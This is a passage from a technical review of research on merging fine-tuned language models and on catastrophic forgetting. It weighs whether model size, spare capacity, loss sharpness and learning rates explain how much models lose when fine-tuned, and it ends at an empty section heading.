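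average loss ≈ L(θ₀ + μ) + Tr(HΣ) / 2k

Σ is the covariance of the task vectors, which measures their spread around their mean. Tr(HΣ) combines this spread with the curvature, so it is large when experts differ in weights to which the loss is sensitive. With one weight, a curvature of 4 and task vectors that vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the tail would be ½ × 4 × 0.1² = 0.02 for one expert, 0.01 for two, and about 0.002 for nine.

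This argument explains why the tail falls roughly as 1/k, but it doesn't show that either the floor or the tail must shrink as models grow. The law's dependence on model size comes entirely from fitting the data.

### How much of the improvement is lower interference

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to merge, in the sense that they have a lower loss for a given number of experts and need fewer experts to get close to the loss floor. With nine experts merged by plain averaging, the loss fell from 0.739 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.430 at 32 billion, a drop of 42 per cent.

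But any better model would have a lower loss. With a single expert, before any merging, the loss was 0.816 in the small model and 0.493 in the large one. The large model's lead was 0.323 before merging and 0.309 after it. Going from one expert to nine reduced the loss by 0.077 in the small model and 0.063 in the large one. As a proportion of the starting loss, the reduction was larger in the large model, at 12.8 per cent against 9.5. Neither comparison suggests that the 42 per cent drop comes mainly from easier merging.

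The fitted law shows the same thing in more detail. The table gives values calculated from the fits for plain averaging in three domains.

| Domain | Floor, 0.5B | Floor, 32B | Tail for one expert, 0.5B | Tail for one expert, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.335 | 0.207 | 0.048 | 0.046 |
| Biology | 1.442 | 0.809 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| Code | 0.560 | 0.333 | 0.063 | 0.036 |

As models grow, the floor falls steeply in every domain, but the tail hardly changes except in code. In five of the nine domains, the fitted γ is practically zero, so the tail barely depends on size. The law doesn't allow γ to be negative, but separate fits to the tail gave slightly negative values for algebra, biology and chemistry, which means the tail grew very slightly with size. Even in code, the shrinking tail accounts for only about 11 per cent of the total improvement with one expert and 2 per cent with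 nine.

The number of experts needed to approach the floor, which is the second part of the definition, depends only on the tail. In code, the small model needs eight experts to come within 0.01 of the floor, and the 32-billion-parameter model needs five. In biology, both need about 18, twice as many as the researchers trained.

The tail is the part of the law that comes closest to measuring interference, because it reflects differences between task vectors. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the variance between task vectors as a proxy for interference. The proxy is imperfect because the variance is positive even when two experts change a weight in the same direction by different amounts, or when only one changes it.

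The floor may also include some of the damage from merging. It is roughly the loss at the average of all the task vectors, where the algebra expert's task vector, for instance, has a weight of only one ninth. If larger models are harmed less by this dilution, their floor would be lower. A fairer test would compare each domain's loss after merging with the loss of the base model and of that domain's own expert, at every size. Without that comparison, most of the fall in the floor could be the ordinary improvement of language models with size.

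Wang and colleagues also report that the differences between merging methods shrink as models grow, in agreement with the PaLM-2 results. Their figures give little support for this, since the methods were close at both the smallest and largest sizes compared here, and slightly further apart at the larger one. With nine experts at 0.5 billion parameters, task arithmetic had a loss 0.7 per cent above that of plain averaging, and TIES had a loss 1.1 per cent below it. At 32 billion, the differences were 1.2 and 2.3 per cent.

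### Why more experts help in one study and hurt in the other

Merging more experts worsened the score in the PaLM-2 experiments but improved the loss in the Qwen experiments. The two studies averaged over different things. Yadav and colleagues tested each merged model on the tasks of the experts that went into it. Each new expert diluted the changes those tasks relied on, so the score relative to the original expert fell.

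Wang and colleagues tested every combination on every domain, including combinations without an expert for that domain. Only one in nine single experts had trained on the domain being tested. Larger combinations are more likely to include the right expert, or at least a related one, such as a geometry expert when the test is algebra. Averaging also cancels some of the changes peculiar to one expert.

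Both trends appear in the same data when it is sorted two ways. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues used task arithmetic to merge every combination of five experts based on Llama 3.1 8B, then tested the merged models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the share of problems solved.

| Experts merged | Average over all combinations | Average over combinations that include the best mathematics expert |
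|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.369 | 0.835 |
| 2 | 0.552 | 0.790 |
| 3 | 0.619 | 0.731 |
| 4 | 0.647 | 0.692 |
| 5 | 0.679 | 0.679 |

Merging more experts gives better results when they are picked at random. When the starting point is already a good mathematics expert, each added expert lowers accuracy, though the merged model gains other skills. That loss is closer to what people usually mean by damage from merging, and the scaling law doesn't describe it.

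The same experiment on Llama 3.2 3B allows a rough comparison of sizes on the experts' own tasks. On GSM8K, the merge of all five experts kept 81 per cent of the best expert's score in the 8-billion-parameter model and 49 per cent in the 3-billion-parameter one. On a programming test, the larger model kept 78 per cent and the smaller 73 per cent. On an instruction-following test, the smaller model kept more, at 66 per cent compared with 46 per cent for the larger. The two models come from different Llama releases and differ in more than size, so these results are weak evidence in either direction.

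### Near-linear fine-tuning

If larger models do suffer less interference, a likely reason is that fine-tuning changes each of their weights less. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) developed this idea while studying why adding task vectors works. They studied CLIP, a family of models that match images with written descriptions.

Adding two task vectors works perfectly if each of them affects only its own task. In symbols, where f(x; θ) is the output of a model with weights θ for an input x,

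f(x; θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + τ₁) for inputs from task 1

f(x; θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + τ₂) for inputs from task 2

For inputs from neither task, the merged model's output should match the base model's. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call this property weight disentanglement. They measure departures from it by counting how often the merged model's prediction differs from that of the model with only the relevant task vector added.

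Size comes in through linearity. When the weights change very little, a network's output changes almost linearly:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ · (gradient of f at θ₀)

In that case, the effects of two task vectors add up. When the changes are larger, the vectors also interact. For example, take a model whose output is the product of two weights, both equal to 1. One expert raises the first weight by 0.1 and another raises the second by 0.1. Each change alone raises the output by 0.1, but together they raise it by 0.21, because 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. The extra 0.01 is an interaction that was absent when each expert was trained. If each change were 0.01 instead, the interaction would be 0.0001, a hundred times smaller. A larger model can spread the changes needed to learn a task across more weights, so each weight may need to change less.

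Linearity doesn't guarantee disentanglement, though. With linearity, the effects of the two vectors add up, but the vector for task 1 could still harm the model's performance on inputs from task 2. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that replacing a fine-tuned model with its linear approximation reduced the interference between tasks but also made the model worse at the tasks themselves.

The evidence on size comes from three CLIP models. Larger models had a wider range of scaling factors over which two task vectors left each other's predictions mostly unchanged. When the task vectors for eight image tasks were added together, the merged models kept 76.5, 80.0 and 88.8 per cent of the experts' accuracy on average. But the first two models have almost the same number of parameters and differ mainly in how finely they divide an image, so the comparison effectively has only two sizes. The largest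 model also divides images most finely.

The larger models' higher accuracy before fine-tuning also inflates these percentages, as in the PaLM-2 experiments. The three models started with average accuracies of 48.4, 55.2 and 64.4 per cent. A rough estimate from the published averages is that 51, 52 and 66 per cent of the improvement from fine-tuning remained after the merge. The largest model still kept the most, but its lead is smaller on this measure than on accuracy relative to the experts.

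Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues mainly argue that near-linear fine-tuning can't fully explain why task arithmetic works. When they added the same task vectors to linear approximations of the models, accuracy fell by 14.3 percentage points in the first model and 9.9 in the largest. The smaller drop fits the idea that larger models are closer to linear, but the non-linear part still mattered at every size. Pre-training was also essential, since merges of models fine-tuned from random starting weights did no better than guessing at any size.

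Smaller weight changes may not always make merging easier. In *CABS+*, merging experts fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.000001 gave an accuracy of 79.2 per cent, compared with 81.3 per cent for experts trained at twenty times that rate. Some of the difference may be because the experts learned less at the lower rate. Rahamim and colleagues also found little connection between the size of the changes and survival after merging.

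Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues did one test on text, with a T5 language model fine-tuned to judge film reviews and to answer science questions. The two task vectors interfered little with each other near the base model. The test covered only one size of T5, so it shows that weight disentanglement occurs in language models but not that it increases with size.

### Measuring interaction in language models

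Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, directly measured the interaction between task vectors in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned LoRA experts for mathematics, code, instruction following and safety. For each pair, they predicted the merged model's next-token probabilities by adding the two experts' effects on the scores that the model converts into probabilities. They measured how far the actual probabilities departed from this prediction, as a percentage of the merged model's total departure from the base model.

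The code and safety experts interacted more than the code and mathematics experts, and the difference didn't shrink as model size increased. On code prompts it was 6.2 percentage points at 0.5 billion parameters, 6.0 at 1.5 billion and 9.5 at 7 billion. On general instructions it was 5.3, 7.6 and 10.6 points. Zhu and colleagues had given the task vectors the same length within each model size, so these differences aren't due to one expert changing its weights more than another.

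This is some evidence against the idea that task vectors disturb one another less in larger models, but it doesn't refute it. The figures compare one pair of experts with another, so interaction could have fallen for both pairs while the difference between them grew. Interaction also isn't always harmful, because the merged model can differ from the prediction in a useful way.

The result also depended heavily on the prompt format. For one set of code prompts, the difference between the pairs was 6.9 points, but it dropped to 0.3 when the researchers put the same prompts into the template used in fine-tuning. Tests of whether the merged models' code ran, which used that template, didn't reliably show the difference either. A merged model can therefore look free of interference on a benchmark that uses the experts' training format and still behave differently when users write prompts in their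 own way.

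## The view that size alone gives no protection

Larger models usually start out better than smaller ones, so they can look more robust without being so. People who hold that size alone gives no protection think this explains much of the evidence that it does. They think a large model trained as hard as a small one towards a new skill loses just as much of its earlier ability. They can cite experiments on instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 80 billion parameters, far larger than the networks behind the original claim that larger models forget less.

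### The same trade-off at three sizes

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on answers that someone else has written. A model trained gently may forget little only because it has learned little, so they trained dozens of copies of the same model with different settings. For supervised fine-tuning they tried five learning rates, four batch sizes, one or two passes through the data, and two schedules for changing the learning rate during training. They plotted each copy's accuracy on the new task against its average score on old tests, kept the copies within two points of the best compromises, and fitted a trade-off curve to them.

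In an appendix, Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the supervised experiment on Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The new task was a set of chemistry questions. The old tests covered common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. Larger models started with higher scores on the old tests, but at every size those scores fell as accuracy in chemistry rose, and the drop was always substantial when chemistry accuracy was high. They conclude that the trade-off doesn't change with size.

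This is a serious challenge to the case for size because it compares models at the same accuracy on the new task. Ramasesh and colleagues compared image networks the same way and got the opposite result. But the chemistry test covers one task, one model family and less than a fivefold range of sizes. Shenfeld and colleagues give no figure for how steeply each curve falls, so a modest advantage for the 14-billion-parameter model could have gone unnoticed. They say they don't know how the largest models would behave.

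Their main finding suggests a reason why size might not matter. They could predict forgetting from how far fine-tuning had shifted the model's answers on the new task, which they measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p₀(y) × ln[p₀(y) / p(y)]

Here p₀(y) is the probability that the base model gives answer y, and p(y) is the probability after fine-tuning. Suppose a question has two equally good answers and the base model gives each with a probability of 0.5. If fine-tuning shifts these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.02. If it shifts them to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51, although the model is no more correct than before.

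In the language models, this divergence accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting. In a small image network, where the researchers could run many more experiments, it accounted for 96 per cent. They worked out which training labels would teach the image network its new task with the smallest divergence, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

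If the shift in a model's answers determines how much it forgets, a larger model is safer only if it can learn the task with a smaller shift. The training method can greatly affect the size of that shift. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so it tends to favour solutions that the model already found plausible. With this method, the 3-billion-parameter model learned chemistry while its old scores stayed almost the same. Increasing the size from 3 to 14 billion parameters without changing the method did not achieve this.

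The image network results also cast some doubt on one explanation for why width should help. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found that the weights of wider networks ended up closer to their starting values. But measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34 to 58 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Networks sometimes forgot a lot after small weight changes or little after large ones.

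### Larger models that forget more

Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a clear relationship between size and forgetting, but in the opposite direction. They used LoRA to fine-tune four Qwen2.5 models on five writing tasks, such as simplifying a text or composing a headline. Each task had only 1,000 training examples, and they averaged the results over seven runs per task. They measured forgetting with the same six tests that Shenfeld and colleagues used.

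| Parameters | Old tests, before | Old tests, after | Points lost | Share lost | Points gained on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 48.1 | 38.8 | 9.3 | 19.2% | 2.3 |
| 3B | 58.4 | 44.0 | 14.4 | 24.7% | 2.1 |
| 7B | 66.2 | 49.1 | 17.1 | 25.9% | 2.6 |
| 14B | 68.3 | 47.4 | 20.9 | 30.6% | 2.9 |

The larger models lost a larger share of their original performance, so their higher starting scores don't explain the pattern. After brief fine-tuning on tasks such as headline writing, the 14-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower on the old tests than the 1.5-billion-parameter model had before any fine-tuning. Riemer and colleagues note that earlier figures from Luo et al. (2023) also show hints of more forgetting in larger models.

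The most likely weakness is the learning rate. Riemer and colleagues chose it in preliminary runs on the 3-billion-parameter model and then used it at every size, so it may have been too high for the largest. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model can, with suitable settings, learn new tasks with little or no forgetting.

Riemer and colleagues also tried two remedies. One was replay, which added a passage of general web text for every training example. It cut the losses by more than half, but they still rose with size, from 2.2 points in the smallest model to 8.5 in the largest. The other was a penalty on the KL divergence from the base model. At moderate strength, it kept the losses to 2 points or less at every size and removed the upward trend, but the gains on the new tasks were somewhat smaller.

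These results show that training on a small, harmless-looking dataset with a common recipe can badly damage a larger model, but they don't establish that larger models are more fragile in general.

### Seven models and 28 benchmarks

In *CapTrack*, the widest test of this view, Thede and colleagues fine-tuned seven instruction-tuned models of 4 to 80 billion parameters, separately on legal and medical data. The supervised training used 60,000 examples, half of them from the chosen field. The preference training used DPO on 126,000 comparisons, about 40 per cent of them from that field. They also tried DPO after supervised training. They measured forgetting, which they define broadly, with 28 benchmarks.

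After training on legal data, the largest model, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen, performed 16.4 per cent worse in other languages. It scored 0.4 per cent higher on a test of general knowledge and 0.7 per cent higher on one of instruction following, so an evaluation limited to those two tests would have found no forgetting.

Thede and colleagues sorted the models into small, medium and large, and found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting. For example, size made no clear difference to losses in multilingual ability, programming or instruction following. The clearest exception was citation, where smaller models lost more. They still formatted citations correctly but named the wrong source more often. Thede and colleagues suggest that accurate citation requires more capacity than most other skills.

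Training method and model family mattered much more than size. With the same data and learning rate, DPO reduced scores by less than 3 per cent on average, whereas supervised fine-tuning reduced them by up to 12.7 per cent. After supervised training on legal data, the length and detail of answers fell by 39 per cent in Gemma models and 36 per cent in Llama models, but by only 3 per cent in Qwen models.

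Those family differences make the comparison of sizes hard to interpret. The table lists the models in each group and the change in each one's score on a legal benchmark after supervised training on legal data.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 4B: +3.2% | 14B: +1.2% | 80B: −0.7% |
| Llama | none | 8B: +9.6% | 70B: 0.0% |
| Gemma | 4B: +1.2% | 12B: +1.5% | none |

The large group contains no Gemma model and the small group contains no Llama model, so averaging over families could hide a real effect of size or create a false one. Only Qwen has a model in all three groups, and its largest model, unlike the rest, is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many parts. (These parts, called "experts", are unrelated to the experts used in merging.) It has 80 billion parameters in total but uses only about 3 billion for any one token,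 which makes it the smallest Qwen model in the study by parameters used per token.

Besides citation, the exceptions include mathematics, completeness of answers, keeping to a required output format and handling requests with missing information. The small and medium models tended to lose more in all of these, and Thede and colleagues describe no ability in which the large models lost more. Some of these patterns rest on very few models. For example, only Llama and Gemma models got worse at handling incomplete requests, and Llama 8B and 70B are the only pair in those families that includes a large model. Still, the results are consistent with a modest benefit from size in some abilities.

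Thede and colleagues report forgetting as a proportion of a model's original score, so the same loss in points looks smaller in a model with a higher original score. Larger models often start with higher scores, so this measure should, if anything, have made them look better, yet they showed no general advantage.

*CapTrack* used the same learning rates for every model, so the large models didn't simply receive gentler training. But this didn't ensure that every model learned the same amount. Llama 8B improved by almost 10 per cent on the legal benchmark, while neither large model improved. Forgetting as much while learning less would be a worse trade-off, which would strengthen the case that size gives no protection. But the large models may have had little left to learn from this kind of data. The pattern also reversed on a test of classifying health advice, where supervised training on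 medical data more than doubled Llama 70B's score and cut Llama 8B's by a third. *CapTrack* therefore can't show how much models of different sizes forget for the same gain, which the chemistry curves in *RL's Razor* were designed to measure.

### Lazy training and the limits of width

*The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, 2025) also raises a theoretical objection to the idea that extra parameters protect old skills. It distinguishes lazy training, in which the features that a network computes from its input hardly change, from feature learning, in which they change to suit the task. Lazy training is similar to the near-linear fine-tuning that may help merging. Feature learning often gives better results on a single task, but features reshaped for a new task may no longer work for the old one.

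Making a network wider can make its training lazier, but whether it does depends on how the designers scale the network's output. Suppose each layer has N units and the network divides its output by a number γ. During training, the activity of a typical unit then changes by an amount proportional to

γ / √N

Under the usual convention, γ = 1. Increasing the width N from 64 units to 4,096 then reduces γ/√N from 1/8 to 1/64, so each unit changes only an eighth as much. Another convention, the maximal update parametrization, is meant to preserve feature learning at any width by setting γ = γ₀√N and adjusting the learning rate to match. The √N cancels, so the change in each unit is proportional to γ₀ and doesn't depend on the width.

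Graldi and colleagues tested both conventions on ResNets that learned to classify pictures in five successive tasks. Wider networks forgot less under the usual convention, but extra width made no difference under the other with γ₀ = 1. The researchers then varied γ₀ to change how lazy the training was. Networks forgot little when γ₀ was below about 0.1, and wider ones forgot less. Forgetting rose sharply above that level, and extra width stopped helping. They conclude that width reduces forgetting only when it also reduces feature learning.

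This would explain why Mirzadeh and colleagues found that width helped, while *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* found no such benefit after longer training. Graldi and colleagues found that longer training changes the features more, which takes the network out of the lazy regime and reduces the advantage of width. Extra layers also increase feature learning under the usual convention, which may be why deeper networks forgot more. When the researchers rescaled the layers to prevent this, depth neither helped nor hurt.

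However, Graldi and colleagues also found that wider networks forgot less when each task contained 40 classes of pictures instead of two. The networks learned features from the first task that also worked for the later ones, so those features changed little. The first task had acted as a kind of pre-training, so this result agrees with that of Ramasesh and colleagues, who found a benefit from size only in pre-trained networks. Language models are extensively pre-trained, so on this account size could protect them as long as fine-tuning leaves their features mostly intact.

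Fine-tuning can change a model's features substantially. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after learning a new task, using a similarity score on which 1 means no change. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning but 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning that reached similar accuracy. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning may therefore change features enough for extra width to stop helping, but this is a conjecture because Graldi and colleagues studied only small image networks. Feature change may also not fully explain forgetting, since it predicted forgetting much less well than the KL divergence did in Shenfeld and colleagues' image network.

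### A higher starting point

Those who think scale protects a model can accept the chemistry curves and still recommend the larger model. Someone choosing a model will usually care more about its final score than about how many points it lost. Suppose a small model scores 58 on old tests and a large one 68, and each loses 10 points while learning the same new skill. The small model ends at 48 and the large one at 58, the small model's original score. The large model may also be better at the new task from the start, and so need less training to reach the accuracy a user wants.

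A model that performs better before fine-tuning doesn't always perform better afterwards. In Riemer and colleagues' experiments, the 14-billion-parameter model still beat the two smallest models after fine-tuning, but it fell behind the 7-billion-parameter model.

Supporters of scale also have evidence that larger models lose less, in addition to starting higher. Liu and Niehues found this in translation, and Harmon and colleagues after instruction tuning. Most of the models that Harmon and colleagues studied were public releases, whose developers had good reason to find settings that worked at each size. These models forgot far less than earlier academic experiments would suggest. Large models might therefore be more robust when developers tune the training for them, even if they are no more robust when every size is trained with the same settings.

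But Harmon and colleagues didn't compare models that had gained the same amount. In their summary of instruction tuning, larger models had fewer right answers turn wrong, but also fewer wrong answers turn right. One would expect both results if the training had simply changed the larger models less. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models are easier to fine-tune when they have had fewer tokens of pre-training text, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from size itself.

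The argument that larger models start from a higher level is also compatible with this view. Larger models may be better overall and still lose as much of their old abilities as smaller models do for each new skill they learn. If so, a developer who fine-tunes a large model has just as much reason to test what it has lost.

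## The view that spare capacity and learning rate matter more than size

People who hold this view accept that larger models often forget less, but they think size is rarely the direct cause. A larger model usually has more spare capacity after pre-training, and developers tend to fine-tune it at a lower learning rate. If these differences explain most of the gap in forgetting, a small model with spare capacity and a low learning rate should be nearly as robust as a large one, and a large model could be fragile without them.

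### Room for new information

The capacity argument in *Forgetting in Language Models* starts from earlier estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. A model with 6 million parameters could then hold 12 to 24 million bits, or 1.5 to 3 megabytes. Pre-training gradually fills this space. Once it is nearly full, the model can learn new information only by overwriting some of what it has stored.

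How full a model gets depends on how much pre-training text it is trained on relative to its size. The most efficient use of a fixed computing budget is to train on about 7 to 20 tokens per parameter. Developers who want a small model that is cheap to run use far more, in some cases up to 60,000. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter has one bit of storage for every 5 to 10 tokens of pre-training text, compared with one bit for every 4,250 to 8,500 tokens for a model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter.

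The researchers pre-trained one 6-million-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter and another on 17,000 (about 100 billion tokens), then fine-tuned both on Spanish. To protect the models' English, they used a form of replay that penalizes any change in a model's predictions on text it had generated itself. The lightly trained model improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained one got worse at English whenever its Spanish improved, and adjusting the penalty only changed the balance between the two. Models of this size that trained on both languages together from the start couldn't reach a low loss on both either, so the order of training wasn't the cause.

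In another experiment, models of different sizes were pre-trained to the same loss, then each was trained on Spanish until it reached a target loss or had gone through the data 100 times. The larger models forgot less. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target but forgot a great deal. With a strong penalty, small models forgot less but failed to reach the target.

Comparing models at the same pre-training loss answers the objection that larger models only look robust because they start out better, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size. A larger model needs less text to reach a given loss, so the larger models here had more parameters and fewer pre-training tokens per parameter. Both differences leave more room for new information, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

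When the researchers fine-tuned models on mathematical text, replay reduced forgetting far more than using a larger model did. A strong penalty on changed predictions for pre-training text removed most of the forgetting. Larger models still forgot less at a given pre-training loss. Developers can use replay even without the original data. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B only the marker that opens a document, and it generated usable replay text. Penalizing changed predictions on that text almost eliminated forgetting while the model learned Verilog, a language for describing computer chips.

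The main weakness is that, apart from the Verilog test and one 205-million-parameter model, the experiments mostly used small models, with up to 46 million parameters. The researchers also inferred spare capacity from size and loss without measuring it. A ratio of 17,000 tokens per parameter is extreme compared with about 850 for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, and it is unclear how close such a model is to full capacity.

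### Longer pre-training can make a model more fragile

A model may also become easier to damage as pre-training goes on, whether or not it has spare capacity. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, saved at different points in its pre-training, on the same instructions. Before fine-tuning, the last copy, trained on 3 trillion tokens, was better than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was worse by up to 3 per cent on a test of instruction following and about 2 per cent on several general tests, and it performed about as well overall as a copy trained on 1.5 trillion. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining.

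The effect seen in OLMo-1B did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. We can't tell from this comparison whether size protected the larger model or its pre-training was too short for its size. The effect began in OLMo-1B at around 2,500 tokens per parameter, while the larger model had only about 430. It would need about 17.5 trillion tokens to reach the same ratio.

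The saved copies also differed in learning rate, because OLMo's developers had lowered it over the course of pre-training. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pre-trained their own models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. After training, they added random noise of a fixed strength to the weights. The noise damaged predictions on general text more in models pre-trained on more tokens. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models with longer pre-training, even though it moved the weights about equally far in all of them.

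A simple network shows why this could happen. It has two layers, each of which only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and during training it learns the features of its data one at a time, starting with the strongest. Suppose each layer has width d, the noise has standard deviation γ, and the newest feature has strength σ. Learning that feature changes the loss of the noisy network by approximately

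change in loss ≈ σ × (2dγ² − σ)

Learning the feature lowers the loss by σ², but it also raises the loss by 2dγ²σ because the larger weights in each layer amplify the noise in the other. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a strong feature with σ = 2 then lowers the loss by 3 overall, while learning a weak one with σ = 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Late in pre-training, when only weak features are left to learn, more training improves the undisturbed network but makes the noisy one worse.

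A lower learning rate in fine-tuning can delay the harm from longer pre-training, but sometimes only by making the model worse at the new task. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned each small model at the rate that gave the best result on the new task. Longer pre-training still eventually raised the fine-tuned models' loss on general text for four of the six tasks, including school mathematics and code.

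In 2022, Ramasesh and colleagues found the opposite in image models. They fine-tuned copies of a vision transformer saved at five points between 50,000 and 250,000 steps of pre-training. The later copies had better trade-off curves between performance on the old and new tasks. They found no case in which longer pre-training made the curve worse in any of their networks or task sequences.

Ramasesh and colleagues mainly tracked accuracy on an earlier fine-tuning task, which a better pre-trained network may retain more easily. Springer and colleagues tracked abilities from pre-training itself. The curves in the image study also came from many learning rates, whereas the OLMo-1B results used only the rate that was best for the new task.

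### Curvature and the learning rate of pre-training

Why would two models of the same size suffer differently from equally large weight changes? Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from a standard approximation. If fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ, the loss on pre-training text rises by roughly

rise in loss ≈ ½ × ‖Δ‖² × κ

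Here ‖Δ‖ is the distance the weights move and κ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. A model with high curvature, which researchers call sharp, sits in a narrow valley of the loss, where even a short move raises the loss a lot. The same move does little harm in a wide valley.

The learning rate of pre-training helps decide which kind of valley a model ends up in. Take a single weight x with loss ½hx², where h is the curvature. The gradient is hx, so one training step with learning rate η gives

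new x = x − ηhx = (1 − ηh)x

The weight gets closer to the minimum only if the curvature h is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Otherwise each step overshoots by at least as much as the one before. The curvature must therefore be below 20 at a learning rate of 0.1, and below 200 at a rate of 0.01. High learning rates push a model out of narrow valleys, where the curvature is high, while the low rates at the end of pre-training let it settle into them. Language models are trained with more complicated algorithms, so the exact limit may not apply to them.

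There is some direct evidence that the end of pre-training matters. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) studied SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, whose developers had kept the learning rate constant for most of pre-training and then lowered it. An estimate of sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply once it fell. In SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. This suggests that lowering the learning rate, and not only training on more text, makes a model fragile. It also fits Bethune and colleagues' scaling law, which includes a constant rise in loss that they traced to the same final stretch of pre-training.

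Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Controlled runs by Springer and colleagues complicate it further. The learning rate fell to zero in all of them, yet models pre-trained on more text were still more sensitive. But a longer run also spends more steps at low learning rates, so these runs don't fully separate the effect of the learning rate from the effect of more text.

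### Testing sensitivity by changing pre-training

Watts and colleagues tested the idea by pre-training models to be less sharp. They used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for weights θ that solve

minimize over θ the largest value of L(θ + ε), for any change ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

L is the pre-training loss and ρ is a small fixed distance. In practice, each step first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there, then returns to the starting point and applies that gradient. This roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

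The researchers pre-trained models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters and fine-tuned them on five datasets at a wide range of learning rates. One 60-million-parameter model was pre-trained on 192 billion tokens. Fine-tuning it on code raised its loss on general text by 0.5 after ordinary pre-training, but by only 0.1 after pre-training with SAM, at the same loss on code. Models pre-trained with SAM also forgot less than ordinary models with the same pre-training loss. This suggests that the benefit doesn't come only from slower learning, which can occur with SAM and might protect models in the same way as stopping pre-training early.

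Two simpler changes to pre-training also reduced forgetting. One was a higher peak learning rate. The other was lowering the rate over only the last 5 per cent of training, even though lowering it over the last 20 per cent gave the best model before fine-tuning. As pre-training loss improved, the ordinary models often became more fragile, even when Watts and colleagues compared the best results from many fine-tuning learning rates. A poor choice of fine-tuning rate is therefore unlikely to explain the whole conflict with the image results, and a more likely reason is that the researchers measured different things.

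In a larger test, Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion with either SAM or the original recipe. The SAM version scored slightly lower before fine-tuning (42.9 against 43.2), but it lost 31 per cent less than the other version after training on mathematics problems and 35 per cent less after instruction tuning. It also lost 40 per cent less when the researchers rounded its weights to 4 bits to save memory. But after training on a music dataset, it lost no less than the other version.

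Curvature explains part of this. In the smaller models, SAM reduced the curvature along the direction that fine-tuning moved the weights. But the approximation above only roughly predicts how much a model forgets. Watts and colleagues found that it usually overestimated the rise in loss, whereas Springer and colleagues found that large weight changes did substantially more damage than it predicted.

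### Where capacity and sensitivity predict different things

Capacity and sensitivity can both cause forgetting. Capacity limits what a model could retain even with ideal training, while sensitivity affects how much more it forgets with ordinary training. The two explanations lead to different predictions in at least four situations.

| Situation | If lack of capacity is the main cause | If sensitivity is the main cause | What researchers found |
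|---|---|---|---|
| Two models have the same size and pre-training loss, but one is less sharp | They forget about equally | The less sharp model forgets less | The less sharp model forgot less |
| Developers lower the learning rate late in pre-training | Forgetting rises gradually as the model sees more text | Forgetting jumps when the rate falls | It jumped in SmolLM3-3B |
| A nearly full model trains with strong replay | It can't learn much without forgetting | Replay prevents nearly all forgetting | The heavily trained 6-million-parameter model couldn't avoid forgetting |
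| A large model trains on very little new text | It forgets little | It may forget a lot if the learning rate is high | A 14-billion-parameter model lost 20.9 points after training on 1,000 examples |

The last result comes from Riemer and colleagues' experiments with short writing tasks, and a rough calculation shows why capacity can't easily explain it. If a model's loss on new text is 2 nats per token, memorizing that text word for word takes about 2.9 bits per token, so three million tokens would need about 9 million bits. That is between a third and three quarters of what a 6-million-parameter model can store, but less than 0.1 per cent of what a 7-billion-parameter model can. A short fine-tuning run should therefore need very little of a large model's capacity, even if the model is nearly full. Continued pre-training on billions of tokens could need much more.

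Damage from random noise separates the explanations less clearly. Noise contains nothing to learn, so it can't compete with old knowledge for space. But a model that has packed information into nearly every weight might also need those weights to be more precise, so a lack of spare capacity could still make it sensitive to noise.

### Similar gains, very different forgetting

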